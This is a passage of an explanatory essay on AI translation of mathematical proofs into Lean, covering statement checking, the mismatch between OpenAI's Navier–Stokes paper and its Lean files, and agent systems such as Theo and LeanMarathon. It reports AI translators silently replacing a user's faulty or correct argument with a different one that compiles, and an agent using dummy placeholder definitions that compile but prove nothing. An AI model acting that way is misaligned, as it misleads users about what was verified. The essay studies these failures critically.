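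The same approach has worked for other famous problems. When OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, it used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical changes. Writing a statement before a proof exists also prevents anyone from shaping it to fit the proof, but the statement can still contain mistakes. The collection's version of one problem by Paul Erdős had an unintended extra hypothesis, though the AI system that solved the problem happened to do so without using that hypothesis.

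One of OpenAI's ten results, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, is a much harder case. The conjecture says that certain infinite groups can be recovered from an algebra of operators built from them. The statement file is 223 lines long and contains 22 new definitions, including those of the algebra and a condition called property (T). Kallel and El Louadi think somebody could read the file in an afternoon, but certifying it would take days and require a specialist in these algebras who also reads Lean fluently. OpenAI recorded the release as reviewed by an AI agent. Four weeks later, mathematicians were still arguing about the result in public, and Kallel and El Louadi knew of no specialist who had published a verdict on the statement.

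Their account suggests that the Lean file had settled more than they acknowledge. The published objection was that the conjecture requires every conjugacy class except the identity's to be infinite, and that the groups lack this property. But Kallel and El Louadi report that the Lean statement includes the property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already accepted a proof that the groups in the theorem have it. Any remaining doubt must concern the other definitions. The definition of property (T), for example, covers only representations up to a certain size, and an expert would have to judge whether that matters.

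The number of new definitions indicates the risk better than the length of the file does. If we again assume that a model gets each definition right 99 percent of the time, the chance of at least one error is about 20 percent for the 22 definitions in the Connes file, and about 3 percent for the 3 that another of the ten results needed.

Missing definitions can also lead an agent to invent empty ones. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports an attempt to formalize an OpenAI result in geometry that depends on advanced number theory, most of which Mathlib lacks. The system forbade new axioms, so the agent represented a number field, one of the theory's basic objects, by a dummy record with placeholder values. The code compiled but proved nothing of interest. The run later stalled because the geometric steps needed actual number fields, which exposed the error in the way Tao predicted. The run would not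 have stalled if the dummy had appeared only in the final statement.

Even so, a few days of a specialist's time is a small effort for a result on a problem that has been open for decades, so Miranda is right about the relative effort. But specialists are hard to find. Kallel and El Louadi argue that AI can produce certified claims much faster than the few qualified people can read them. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalize research in economics and computation, likewise calls the checking of statements its main bottleneck and most common source of errors. Reusing definitions should help, since one that experts have checked once can serve many later theorems, and AI reviewers may take over much of the reading.

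### What step 1 can claim for statements

By late 2026, step 1 is close to true for statements whose definitions are already in Mathlib. The best models make few detectable errors on university-level material, and a person who reads Lean can check a final theorem in a small fraction of the time its proof would take. Step 1 holds at least as well for many famous problems, because people have already written and reviewed their Lean statements.

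When a theorem needs many new definitions, the evidence doesn't show that models can translate it reliably without expert review. The closest measurement is the audit of OpenMath, in which roughly a third or more of the statements diverged from the book. OpenMath's agents ran on a model from early 2026. Newer models may do much better, but nobody seems to have tested them on comparable material. For theorems like these, step 1 should be that models can translate statements reliably once a specialist has checked the definitions. The time this check takes grows with the number of definitions, regardless of the proof's length. The check is also part of the fixed cost F of entering a new field, and more computing power reduces that part only to the extent that people are willing to trust a model's reading in place of an expert's.

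## Whether the Lean proof is the proof that was written

If a Lean statement has the intended meaning and the kernel has accepted a proof of it, the theorem is as certain as Lean can make it. The accompanying written proof may still be wrong, because the system that wrote the Lean version may have used a different argument. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that the two proofs differ in OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which the company published both as a paper and as a Lean proof.

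### Guided proof and faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also distinguish guided proof from faithful translation, both of which are called autoformalization. A guided proof succeeds if it compiles without `sorry` or extra axioms. A faithful translation must preserve the meaning of every definition, lemma and argument in the text, so substituting a different claim counts as a failure even if that claim is provable.

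The kernel can check whether a guided proof has succeeded, but there is no such test for whether a translation is faithful. *LeanSide* (2026) lists several methods researchers use to measure faithfulness. Some compare the meaning of each written step with its Lean counterpart. Others check whether the Lean proof has the same intermediate claims as the written one, with the same dependencies among them. A third group gives the translator reworded or invalid steps to see whether it silently changes or repairs what the user meant.

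### A loop that rewards repair

Systems usually produce guided proofs by trial and error. The system drafts a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, runs Lean, revises the draft if Lean rejects it, and stops at the first version that Lean accepts. No step compares the reasoning in the two proofs. If the written proof contains a real error, the system can finish only by departing from it, so this process favors replacing a faulty argument with a sound one.

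Bastounis and colleagues show this with a school-level example. The theorem is that x^3 − x^2 − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. Their deliberately bad proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)^2 and claims that both factors are nonnegative when x ≥ −1. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1. The second claim is also false, since x − 1 is negative whenever x < 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)^2(x + 1), which is nonnegative when x ≥ −1 because both of its factors are.

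They gave the bad proof to GPT-6 Astra, presented it as the user's own, and asked for the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. Astra returned a correct proof with the correct factorization. A proof of this kind can be very short:

```lean
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have key : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [key]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
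```

If the line labelled `key` contained the user's factorization, `ring` would fail because the two sides are not equal. A faithful translator would have to stop there and report the problem. A user who sees only that the code compiles may conclude that Lean has verified the incorrect proof.

Astra also replaced a correct proof. The theorem was that, for a real symmetric matrix A, the diagonal entries of A^2 add up to at least 0. The written proof changes coordinates to make A diagonal, so that the sum becomes the sum of A's squared eigenvalues. The Lean proof keeps the original matrix and uses its symmetry to rewrite the sum as the sum of the squares of all of A's entries. The Lean proof is arguably better because it skips an unnecessary step, but skipping it meant Lean never checked the change of coordinates.

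Two chatbot sessions can show that replacement happens, but not how often. The robustness test by Gui and colleagues, which included edits to proofs as well as theorem statements, gives some idea of the frequency. In one problem they changed "Rewrite 4 as 2^2" to "Rewrite 4 as 5^2", and ProofBridge's Lean proof still contained 4 = 2^2. Among outputs that clearly used either the edited or the original version, ProofBridge kept about 42 percent of the changed numbers and symbols, and ProofFlow, the other system built for proof translation, kept about 26 percent. The other five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept about 6 percent on average.

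In another test, they deleted the justification for a step but kept its conclusion, so that a faithful translation would have a visible gap. On competition problems, the models filled the gap in 57 to 86 percent of the clear cases. The smallest prover left the most gaps unfilled, mainly because it often left the whole proof empty.

These models each gave a single answer per problem, so repeated attempts cannot explain most of the repairs. Gui and colleagues attribute them to training, where the models saw well-formed proofs and learned to write what usually comes next. Their prompts also asked for Lean code that compiles, and a translation that preserves a false step cannot compile. A prompt that asked the models to keep errors might have produced better results. The tests also didn't include models as recent as Astra.

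### Where the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof differ

OpenAI describes the Lean files in its repository as "formalizations of the results presented in" the paper. That wording leaves open whether the Lean proofs use the same arguments as the paper. Bastounis and colleagues describe two places where the paper and the Lean files differ.

The first is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. It concerns a function F on a two-dimensional torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined, and an operator N that differentiates functions in one fixed direction. According to the paper, bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are enough to bound the derivatives of N⁻¹F up to order m, where N⁻¹ undoes N. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it needs bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 5 to reach the same conclusion.

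The extra derivative comes from how the Lean proof shows that a sum is finite. Both proofs break F into waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. If F has r bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency k has size at most about |k|^(−r). Undoing N can multiply that size by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m. With r = m + 4, the waves of the result therefore shrink like |k|^(−3). The number of frequencies at a distance of about s from zero grows like s, so the total behaves like the sum of s · s^(−3) = 1/s^2, which is finite. With r = m + 3, it would behave like the sum of 1/s, which is infinite. The Lean proof relies on an auxiliary theorem that uses four derivatives, rather than three, to make the sum finite. Undoing N and taking m derivatives use another m + 1, which brings the total to m + 5.

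By this calculation, the paper's estimate follows from the bound it cites for undoing N, and the Lean version just requires one more derivative than necessary. The extra derivative is always available because the functions involved have derivatives of every order. The final theorem evidently doesn't need the sharper estimate, since Lean's kernel accepted a proof without it. But Lean has not checked the estimate printed in the paper, so someone who cites Lemma 8.6 for another purpose can't rely on the Lean files.

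The second difference is more fundamental. To prove that two solutions of the equations have the same velocity, the paper has to show that the pressure difference between them contributes little near the edge of a large region of radius about R. It bounds this contribution, the pressure flux, in terms of B, which measures the size of the velocity difference within the region. The Lean bound also involves A, which measures how quickly the velocity difference varies from place to place. In the table, C is a constant that doesn't depend on R.

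| | Written paper | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the pressure flux | (C/R)·[(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)] | C·[(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R^2) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)] |
| Times covered | Almost every time | Every time |
| Main tool | A bound on the Riesz transforms in L^(3/2), cited from the literature | A bound on the Riesz transforms in L^2, plus a Sobolev inequality |

The two bounds have the same last term, because R^(−3/4) divided by R is R^(−7/4), but their first terms differ. The paper's other estimates don't let us remove A and recover the printed bound. Neither version is stronger in every respect, and the Lean proof covers a slightly larger set of times.

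The two proofs also use different bounds on the Riesz transforms, which recover the pressure from the velocity. The paper bounds them in L^(3/2) and the Lean proof in L^2, which are two ways of measuring a function's size. The L^(3/2) bound is a substantial theorem that the paper can cite, while the L^2 bound follows easily from how the transforms act on waves. A Lean proof cannot cite a book, so if it needs a theorem that isn't in the library, somebody has to prove that theorem in Lean. That may be why the system used L^2, although Bastounis and colleagues don't offer this explanation. If it is right, changes like this will be common wherever a paper relies on results that nobody has formalized.

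They found the differences with Astra's help. Each time, they told it which lemma or bound worried them and asked it to point out discrepancies, and it answered in about three minutes. The prompts were leading, so they had to check the answers by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the problem. They did not measure what share of the paper's lemmas differ. They also expect to find mistranslations in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but have only looked at it briefly.

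Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Hansen, who led the team at Cambridge, thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy, Deutschlandfunk Nova reports, and told Hindustan Times that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Two distinct proofs would be fine for the theorem, but the Lean files would then not certify the written proof.

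Few Lean specialists seem to have responded in public. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of the best known, told a meeting at the Royal Society that the AI companies are doing only one part of the job. Rute (2025) had earlier observed on the Lean community's forum that mathematicians, especially those who did not know Lean well, were finding that AI tools could often convert their written proofs into Lean. Mathematicians who do not know Lean well are also the least likely to notice that the Lean proof differs from the one they wrote. Rute thought the community was not yet equipped to deal with such developments.

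Mathematicians care about the written proof because it is where they look for ideas. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), several said they believed the Navier–Stokes proof but had learned little from its 166 dense pages. A reader working through those pages needs to know whether each step holds.

AI-written papers do contain mistakes of this kind. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three of them a day later. A sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other papers used. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs. Not all of the manuscripts had Lean versions, and a Lean version would not necessarily have exposed the sign error, because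 if the theorem was true, a system running the acceptance loop could have corrected the sign in Lean and left the mistake in the paper.

### A translator that must always answer

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general theorem. In their summary, resolving ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether a given computer program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this in every case.

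They consider a special kind of ambiguity. For example, a textbook author might pick any polynomial p with integer coefficients in a variable n and k further variables, and define N as the least natural number n for which p(n, x_1, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no such N, and the remark isn't about any number. On their definition, a faithful translator must then refuse to translate it.

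They prove that if k is at least 9, no algorithm can tell for every polynomial on the list whether N exists, even with access to an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. The proof uses a classical result to turn any program into a polynomial whose equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. Nine extra variables are enough for this. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. The device could settle whether the program halts on input 0, then on input 1, and so on, but this search never ends if the program halts on every input. They obtain harder and harder problems, with no upper limit, by adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition.

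Their worked example shows that Lean can accept the remark even when N doesn't exist. Let p be x_1 + x_2 − n, with only two extra variables. The equation p = 0 always has the solution x_1 = n, x_2 = 0, so N doesn't exist. But a translator can define N with Mathlib's `sInf`, which returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Then N is 0, r is 1, and `ring` proves the identity, so the code compiles although the original remark has no meaning. Division by zero can cause the same kind of problem.

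The theorem applies only to a translator that must always answer correctly, either with a faithful translation or with a refusal because none exists. It does not apply to a translator that may also reply "I can't tell". For example, Mathlib has another function, `Nat.find`, which returns the least number with a property but requires a proof that such a number exists. A translator restricted to `Nat.find` could not make the mistake in the earlier example, but it would sometimes fail on remarks that do make sense because it could not find the existence proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator must leave some cases undecided, and they promise designs in later papers.

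It is also a worst-case result, about a method that has to work for every polynomial on an infinite list. We can't infer from it how often such cases occur in ordinary papers. Authors who define the least number with some property have usually shown that one exists, and a translator can use their argument. Proof search has the same kind of worst-case limit, since no algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, but AI systems still prove hard theorems.

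The theorem doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes differences either, because the paper's m + 4 is unambiguous and a translator could have written it in Lean and tried to prove it. The acceptance loop is a much better explanation, and people can change it.

### Holding a translator to the text

Fixing more statements in advance would keep the Lean proof closer to the written one. In guided proof, people approve only the Lean version of the final theorem. They could also approve Lean versions of the paper's lemmas before any proving starts, and require the proof to go through them. The system would then have had to prove Lemma 8.6 with m + 4 derivatives or report that it could not. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) describes a step in this direction, a system called Trellis. Its designers fix a set of approved Lean statements at the outset and require the AI agents to keep adding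 meaningful detail to the way the proof is divided into parts.

This gives up the main reduction in checking, which is that a reader who only wants to establish a theorem can skip the intermediate lemmas, as Tao's example showed. To certify a paper, somebody has to compare every lemma with its Lean version, and each comparison is another chance to miss a mistranslation. Even then, the system may prove each lemma in its own way, which would certify the lemma but not the few lines of argument the paper gives for it. To certify those as well, people would have to specify the individual steps, and the comparison would become nearly as long as the paper.

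Translations of whole books can go badly wrong. Bastounis and colleagues report that in the spring of 2026 Meta announced it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. Members of the Lean community soon objected. One examined a book in which Meta counted 56 percent of the target statements as formalized, and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Another found that the algebraic geometry translation had succeeded only where Mathlib already contained the material. Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful. These are forum comments about individual books, but they agree with the textbook audits described earlier.

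Another approach is to translate the Lean proof back into prose. This is already happening with OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. OpenAI gave the model's 1,147-page written proof to a committee of physicists, who released the Lean code but withheld the document. Within hours other groups were using AI agents to derive explanations from the code, according to the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, which also disputes that the result amounts to what OpenAI claimed. Bastounis and colleagues point out that somebody must still check that the new prose matches the Lean proof. They are right, but each step of the new prose at least has a checked counterpart that a doubtful reader can look up. Back-translation cannot verify the original paper, because someone would still have to compare the meaning of the old and new prose to show that they contain the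 same argument.

The new prose may also be hard to read. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written Lean proofs with Mathlib. An intermediate claim makes a proof smaller if the author proves it once and uses it several times. Yet 40 percent of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 percent of Mathlib's. Many of the claims were therefore not reused enough to make the proofs smaller, and a reader who tries to match them with the lemmas of a paper will often find no corresponding lemma.

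### Proving the theorem or certifying the argument

The Navier–Stokes differences are not evidence against inheritance, step 2 of the argument, because inheritance needs only guided proof. OpenAI's system proved the theorem in Lean even though it changed the proof's reasoning.

Repairs help inheritance. Earlier, p was the probability that an informal proof is correct and q the probability that a correct one leads to a Lean proof, which gave a success rate of pq. Let r be the probability that the system finds a Lean proof when the informal one is faulty. The success rate then rises to pq + (1 − p)r. But the probability that the written proof is correct, given that the system found a Lean proof, is pq / (pq + (1 − p)r), which falls as r rises. The figures below use p = 0.8 and q = 0.9.

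| r, chance of a Lean proof from a faulty written one | Theorems proved in Lean | Chance that the written proof is correct, given a Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 80% |

In the last row the Lean proof provides no information about the written one, whose chance of being correct stays at 80 percent. Bastounis and colleagues write as if this were always so. It is nearly so for the cubic, because Astra could have proved that theorem without help. For a theorem as hard as Navier–Stokes, r was probably lower than q, since a system that starts from a broken strategy is less likely to reach a proof. A Lean proof there gives the paper some support and also rules out any error that makes the final theorem false. That support will shrink as provers improve, because a stronger prover depends less on the written proof it receives.

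A system can therefore suit one use of Lean better than the other, and improvements in guided proof may widen that gap. An engineer who needs to know that a program meets its specification can accept any Lean proof of it. But someone who wants to use Lean to certify a model's written reasoning needs a faithful translation of that reasoning, and a high success rate at guided proof doesn't show that a system can provide one.

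## How an informal proof becomes a Lean proof

Most systems that produce guided proofs now follow the same steps. Somebody first settles on the Lean statement. The system then drafts a proof in prose, splits it into intermediate claims, writes those claims in Lean with a gap where each proof should go, and tries to fill the gaps. When Lean reports an error, the system revises the step that failed or changes the plan.

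### Draft, sketch and prove

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) introduced the core of this method. The researchers worked in Isabelle because it had the best tool for closing small gaps, Sledgehammer, which passes a claim to several automatic provers.

One of their examples is that 10a ≤ 28a^2 + 1 for every real number a. The informal proof completes the square. Since (a − 5/28)^2 is never negative, expanding it and multiplying by 28 gives 28a^2 − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0, and 25/28 is less than 1. In Lean, a sketch of this proof could look like this:

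```lean
theorem quadratic (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a^2 + 1 := by
  have c1 : (a - 5/28)^2 = a^2 - 5/14 * a + 25/784 := by sorry
  have c2 : 0 ≤ a^2 - 5/14 * a + 25/784 := by sorry
  have c3 : 0 ≤ 28 * a^2 - 10 * a + 25/28 := by sorry
  sorry
```

Each `sorry` marks a gap. The tactic `ring` closes the first, and the second claim follows from `c1` because a square is never negative. `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, closes the last two. If the draft had a wrong coefficient in `c1`, `ring` would fail on that line, and the error message would show where to revise.

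Jiang and colleagues gave a language model three informal proofs with matching sketches and asked it to write a sketch for another proof. Sledgehammer and eleven simpler tactics then had to close every gap in the sketch. On 244 competition problems, these tools proved 20.9 percent without any sketch. The share rose to 39.3 percent with sketches based on human proofs, and to 38.9 percent with sketches based on drafts from Minerva, a language model trained on mathematics. The system could try up to 100 sketches per problem, but it never revised a sketch that failed because a gap stayed open.

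They also had the model write sketches from the formal statement without an informal proof, and it still reached 34.0 percent. So only about 5 of the 18 percentage points gained came from the informal proof, and the rest came from cutting the problem into steps.

### What the 2026 systems changed

In 2025 gasstationmanager suggested sketching recursively, writing a more detailed sketch for any gap that is hard to fill. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami et al., 2026) describes such a system, Theo. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and uses no model trained specifically for Lean. One session coordinates many smaller agents and can return to any earlier stage.

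Theo starts by defining the concepts in the theorem that Mathlib lacks. One agent lists these concepts, and for each one, another agent proposes well-known facts about it. Several others then write competing definitions and try to prove those facts. If the proofs fail, the definition is probably wrong or awkward to use. In the kinetic theory example, trying to prove that the class contains a nonzero function would have exposed the faulty definition.

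A critic agent first questions the prose draft of the proof until it finds no more gaps. Other agents then split the draft into lemmas, and Theo proves the main theorem from those lemmas before trying to prove the lemmas. This order saves work because a lemma can be true but too weak to help prove the theorem. When an attempt fails, the prover reports whether a hypothesis is missing, a lemma is too weak or the search is just stuck, and the coordinator responds accordingly. A separate tool checks that the statement is exactly the same, character for character, so a prover cannot succeed by weakening it.

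Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested Theo on 32 randomly chosen problems from PutnamBench, a collection of 672 undergraduate competition problems already stated in Lean. Theo wrote its own informal proofs, without internet access, and proved all 32 theorems. This result puts its success rate on the whole collection above roughly 91 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The researchers also ran Theo on the main theorems of seven research papers, five from a leading conference in theoretical computer science and two from OpenAI, and had experts check the statements. Two of the resulting Lean proofs rely only on Lean's standard axioms, while the other five each assume one to three further results.

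LeanMarathon keeps its plan in one Lean file, where every lemma has a formal statement, a prose statement and a prose proof. One kind of agent writes the plan from the paper, and a second checks the plan's target theorems against a human-supplied list of statements. A third kind, the workers, then prove lemmas in parallel, and a fourth repairs the plan. A worker may not change the statement of its lemma. Before trying to prove the lemma, the worker looks for a counterexample, and in one case it showed that a lemma implied 1 ≤ 0.

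*LeanMarathon* reports that its system formalized all seven target theorems from two 2026 papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős, and proved 258 lemmas and theorems along the way. The system ran on GPT-5.5, and its three runs would have cost $189, $257 and $624 at list prices. Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, spent more than 40 hours on one of the papers and more than 24 on the other, and proved none of the targets it attempted.

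An earlier version of LeanMarathon, whose repair agent could not see the paper's proof, failed on one of these papers. The agent invented machinery that the paper never used, and after twelve days the file still had 26 gaps and none of the four target theorems. The new version, whose repair agent reads the paper, finished in about three days. The developers also changed the rule for when workers could give up, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving the agent the proof. But it suggests that an informal proof helps much more on research papers than on competition problems, where it added 5 points.

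### The inheritance inequality

We can now state inheritance more precisely. Take a problem with a correct Lean statement. As before, p is the chance of a correct informal proof and q the chance that the system can turn such a proof into Lean. If f is the chance that it finds a Lean proof by any route, then

f ≥ p × q.

This holds because translation is only one of the routes. Repaired drafts, and Lean proofs found without a draft, can make f larger.

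Retrying the translation raises q, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, then after k attempts q = 1 − (1 − s)^k. Suppose the system finds a correct informal proof 60 percent of the time and each translation attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time. With 8 attempts, q is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 0.94. The bound on the system's success rate in Lean is then 0.6 × 0.94, or about 0.57, so the system would prove in Lean nearly everything it can prove in prose.

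Now suppose a fifth of the problems need definitions the library lacks, retries never succeed on them, and the system proves them informally as often as it proves the rest. The bound then falls to 0.8 × 0.57, or about 0.45.

| Translation attempts | Bound if retries can always help | Bound if a fifth of problems never translate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
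| 16 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0.48 |

More attempts cannot close the gap between 0.48 and 0.60, and the success rate of a single attempt is a poor guide to the size of such a gap. A model that always translates 30 percent of proofs and never translates the rest would have the same first-attempt rate, but its bound would stay at 0.18 however often it tried. To estimate q, researchers therefore need to see how success grows with repeated attempts and look at the problems that remain.

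### Why some proofs keep failing

Missing theory is the clearest cause. Theo and LeanMarathon both tried to formalize OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. LeanMarathon stalled because it forbids new axioms and Mathlib lacks the number theory the proof needs. Theo assumed two 1960s results about number fields as axioms and proved everything else in 14,831 lines of Lean. People compared the two axioms with the published results.

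Theo proved only that the conjecture is false if those two results hold. A journal's referees would accept the same citations, so most mathematicians would consider this a minor caveat. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also propose chaining papers, so that a theorem proved in one Lean project can replace an axiom in another. But someone still has to formalize the older results before the proof can rely on Lean's standard axioms alone.

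Authors also leave steps to the reader. One theorem that LeanMarathon formalized has a proof of about 62 lines in the paper, with no intermediate lemmas. The Lean version needed roughly 84 lemmas and theorems, including about 14 for a step described as "a routine calculation" and 22 for the phrase "an induction gives". Shafto gives a similar example in *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, a 2026 talk about research he manages for the US defence agency DARPA. Formalizing one theorem took 39 definitions and lemmas, although the whole paper it came from contained only 19.

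Most of this expansion takes only computing time, because a system can work out a true step that an author skipped. It cannot prove a false step, however. Theo found a counterexample to a lemma in a published paper by Huy Tuan Pham on covers of families of sets. The paper uses that lemma to prove an important bound. Theo could not prove the bound another way, so it assumed the bound as an axiom. The paper's theorems may well be true, but this work did not produce a complete proof of them, formal or informal. In the inequality, such a failure lowers p, the chance of a correct informal proof, and gives no information about q. LeanMarathon also found a gap in a published proof, but repaired it by weakening one of the lemmas.

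Diagrams and appeals to intuition are harder to assess. The tests of Theo and LeanMarathon don't single out proofs that rely on them. A topologist may prove that two knots are the same by drawing how one deforms into the other, and a translator then has to turn the drawings into explicit functions. Min and colleagues give an example from hardware design, where engineers combine text with timing diagrams. One specification requires a signal to remain stable, but only the diagram shows that this requirement starts in the next clock cycle. A translator that reads only the text would get the specification wrong, and trying again would not help.

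The main reason for cutting proofs into pieces is that a long proof is hard to get right in a single pass, even when every step is easy. Suppose a proof has 100 lemmas, and each attempt at a lemma succeeds with probability 0.3. The chance of getting all 100 right in a single pass is 0.3^100, which is effectively zero. A system that can save each finished lemma needs about 3.3 attempts per lemma on average, or about 333 in total.

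The calculation assumes that finished lemmas stay finished, which isn't always true. In LeanMarathon's longest run, the repair agent reopened the same lemma in ten rounds and had to discard twelve complete proofs because other statements changed. The run still succeeded after 71 hours of combined agent time, so proofs of this size can be translated, but their length means it takes a lot of agent time.

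### Translating whole theories

In their position paper on the first of these obstacles, Min and colleagues argue that researchers should aim to translate complete theories, with their axioms, definitions, notation, lemmas, proofs and tactics, into libraries that fit together. They picture such a library as a tower. For Euclidean geometry, the bottom layer contains points and basic relations such as lying on the same side of a line. Angles and triangles come next, then notation and supporting lemmas, and finally theorems such as Pythagoras's. A system that translates single statements works on the top layer and needs people to have already built the layers below. Mathlib still lacks even some standard undergraduate topics.

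They answer three alternative views. The first favours informal reasoning over formal work. They reply that checked proofs make it easier to trust other people's contributions and that formal provers can improve through search.

According to the second view, proving theorems is the real goal, and translation is mainly a way to make training data for provers. Advocates of translation reply that someone has to supply provers with statements that people care about. In hardware verification, mature tools already do much of the proving, and writing the specifications is the bottleneck. This is a good reason to value translation, but it supports translating single statements as much as whole theories.

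Supporters of the third view would focus on single statements, because recent successes have come from translating one lemma at a time. Min and colleagues reply that these successes depended on Mathlib and on detailed blueprints by human experts. They add that major discoveries often need new abstractions, as when Galois used groups to show that no general formula in radicals solves fifth-degree equations. The need for new abstractions matters less for inheritance, which starts from an existing proof.

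Theo and LeanMarathon have weakened the point about blueprints, since both systems write their own plans from ordinary papers. The point about libraries is stronger. Theo defines only what each theorem needs, and one of the seven papers needed eleven new types of object. Two such projects may define the same concept in incompatible ways, making it hard for either to use the other's theorems. The seven formalized papers therefore don't form a library that would make an eighth much easier to formalize.

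In the example above, a fifth of the problems are out of reach only because the library doesn't yet contain the theory they need. Once somebody builds that theory, retries can work on those problems too. The largest formalizations of 2026 show that AI systems can now do a great deal of this building, but it is a separate task from translating any one proof.

### General models and Lean specialists

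Soltani Moakhar and colleagues say that general models, which developers train heavily on ordinary programming, now outperform smaller models trained for Lean. They compare published results on all 672 problems in PutnamBench:

| System | Main model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, at most 10 tool calls | General | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Trained for Lean | 7.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Trained for Lean | 12.8% |
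| AxProverBase, 50 tool calls | General (Claude Opus 4.5) | 54.3% |
| Hilbert | General (Gemini 2.5 Pro) with Goedel-Prover-V2 | 68.8% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Trained for Lean | 86.5% |
| Aleph, largest budget | General (GPT-5.2) | 99.4% |

The best result in the table comes from a general model, but general training was not enough by itself. GPT-5, limited to ten tool calls, solved fewer problems than any of the three specialists listed. Seed-Prover 1.5, a specialist with a large computing budget, beat every other system except Aleph. Persistence and the ability to use Lean's feedback seem to matter at least as much as the kind of training.

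A newer test gives specialists a larger role. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model of 119 billion parameters for Lean. They also improved its harness, the software that controls which tools a model can use, what it remembers and when it stops. They alternated between having a coding agent rewrite the harness to suit the model and using reinforcement learning to train the model inside the new harness. The reward rose in steps. A proof with gaps earned some reward if Lean accepted the file, and a correct statement counted for more than a complete proof of the wrong one.

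Their test has 771 theorems with proofs and no public Lean versions. For 700 of them, Claude Code wrote the prose from formal proofs in Mizar, another proof assistant. The other 71 come from a textbook. Each system had four attempts to write both the statement and a complete proof in Lean, and two AI judges decided whether the Lean statement kept the original meaning. AIProver succeeded on 36.7 percent by itself, compared with 18.4 percent for Aristotle and at most 2.3 percent for older Lean models that answer in a single turn. The next table compares general coding agents working alone, with the Numina-Lean-Agent harness, and with AIProver as a helper.

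| Coding agent | Alone | With Numina-Lean-Agent | With AIProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 34.1% | 44.5% | 62.4% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 41.9% | 72.5% | 79.8% |

Claude Code beat the specialist when each worked alone, but the two did far better together. The Numina harness alone brought Claude Code to 72.5 percent, so much of its improvement did not require a specially trained model. Codex gained more from the specialist. Jana and colleagues trained AIProver on other Mizar material, which may have given it an advantage on this test. A model wrote the test's informal proofs from complete formal ones, so they probably skip fewer steps than a research paper does, and all the systems' scores may be inflated as a result.

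The same results show that translation on this test failed mostly at the statement and its definitions, and hardly ever at the proof. Claude Code alone produced a file that Lean accepted for 92.2 percent of the theorems, but a correct statement for only 41.9 percent. It had a complete proof for essentially all of the theorems it stated correctly, though these may have been the easier ones. The inheritance inequality applies only when the statement is correct, so these figures are consistent with a high q for those theorems, but the inequality does not cover the many others.

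General models are strong enough that p and q can rise together without a separate translator, which supports inheritance. But in this test the same model's score nearly doubled when it had the right help, at about $1.55 per attempt, so a model's ability to write proofs in prose doesn't determine how many of them a user can turn into Lean. Neither agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, and a specialist may help those models less.

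## How much informal ability has carried over by late 2026

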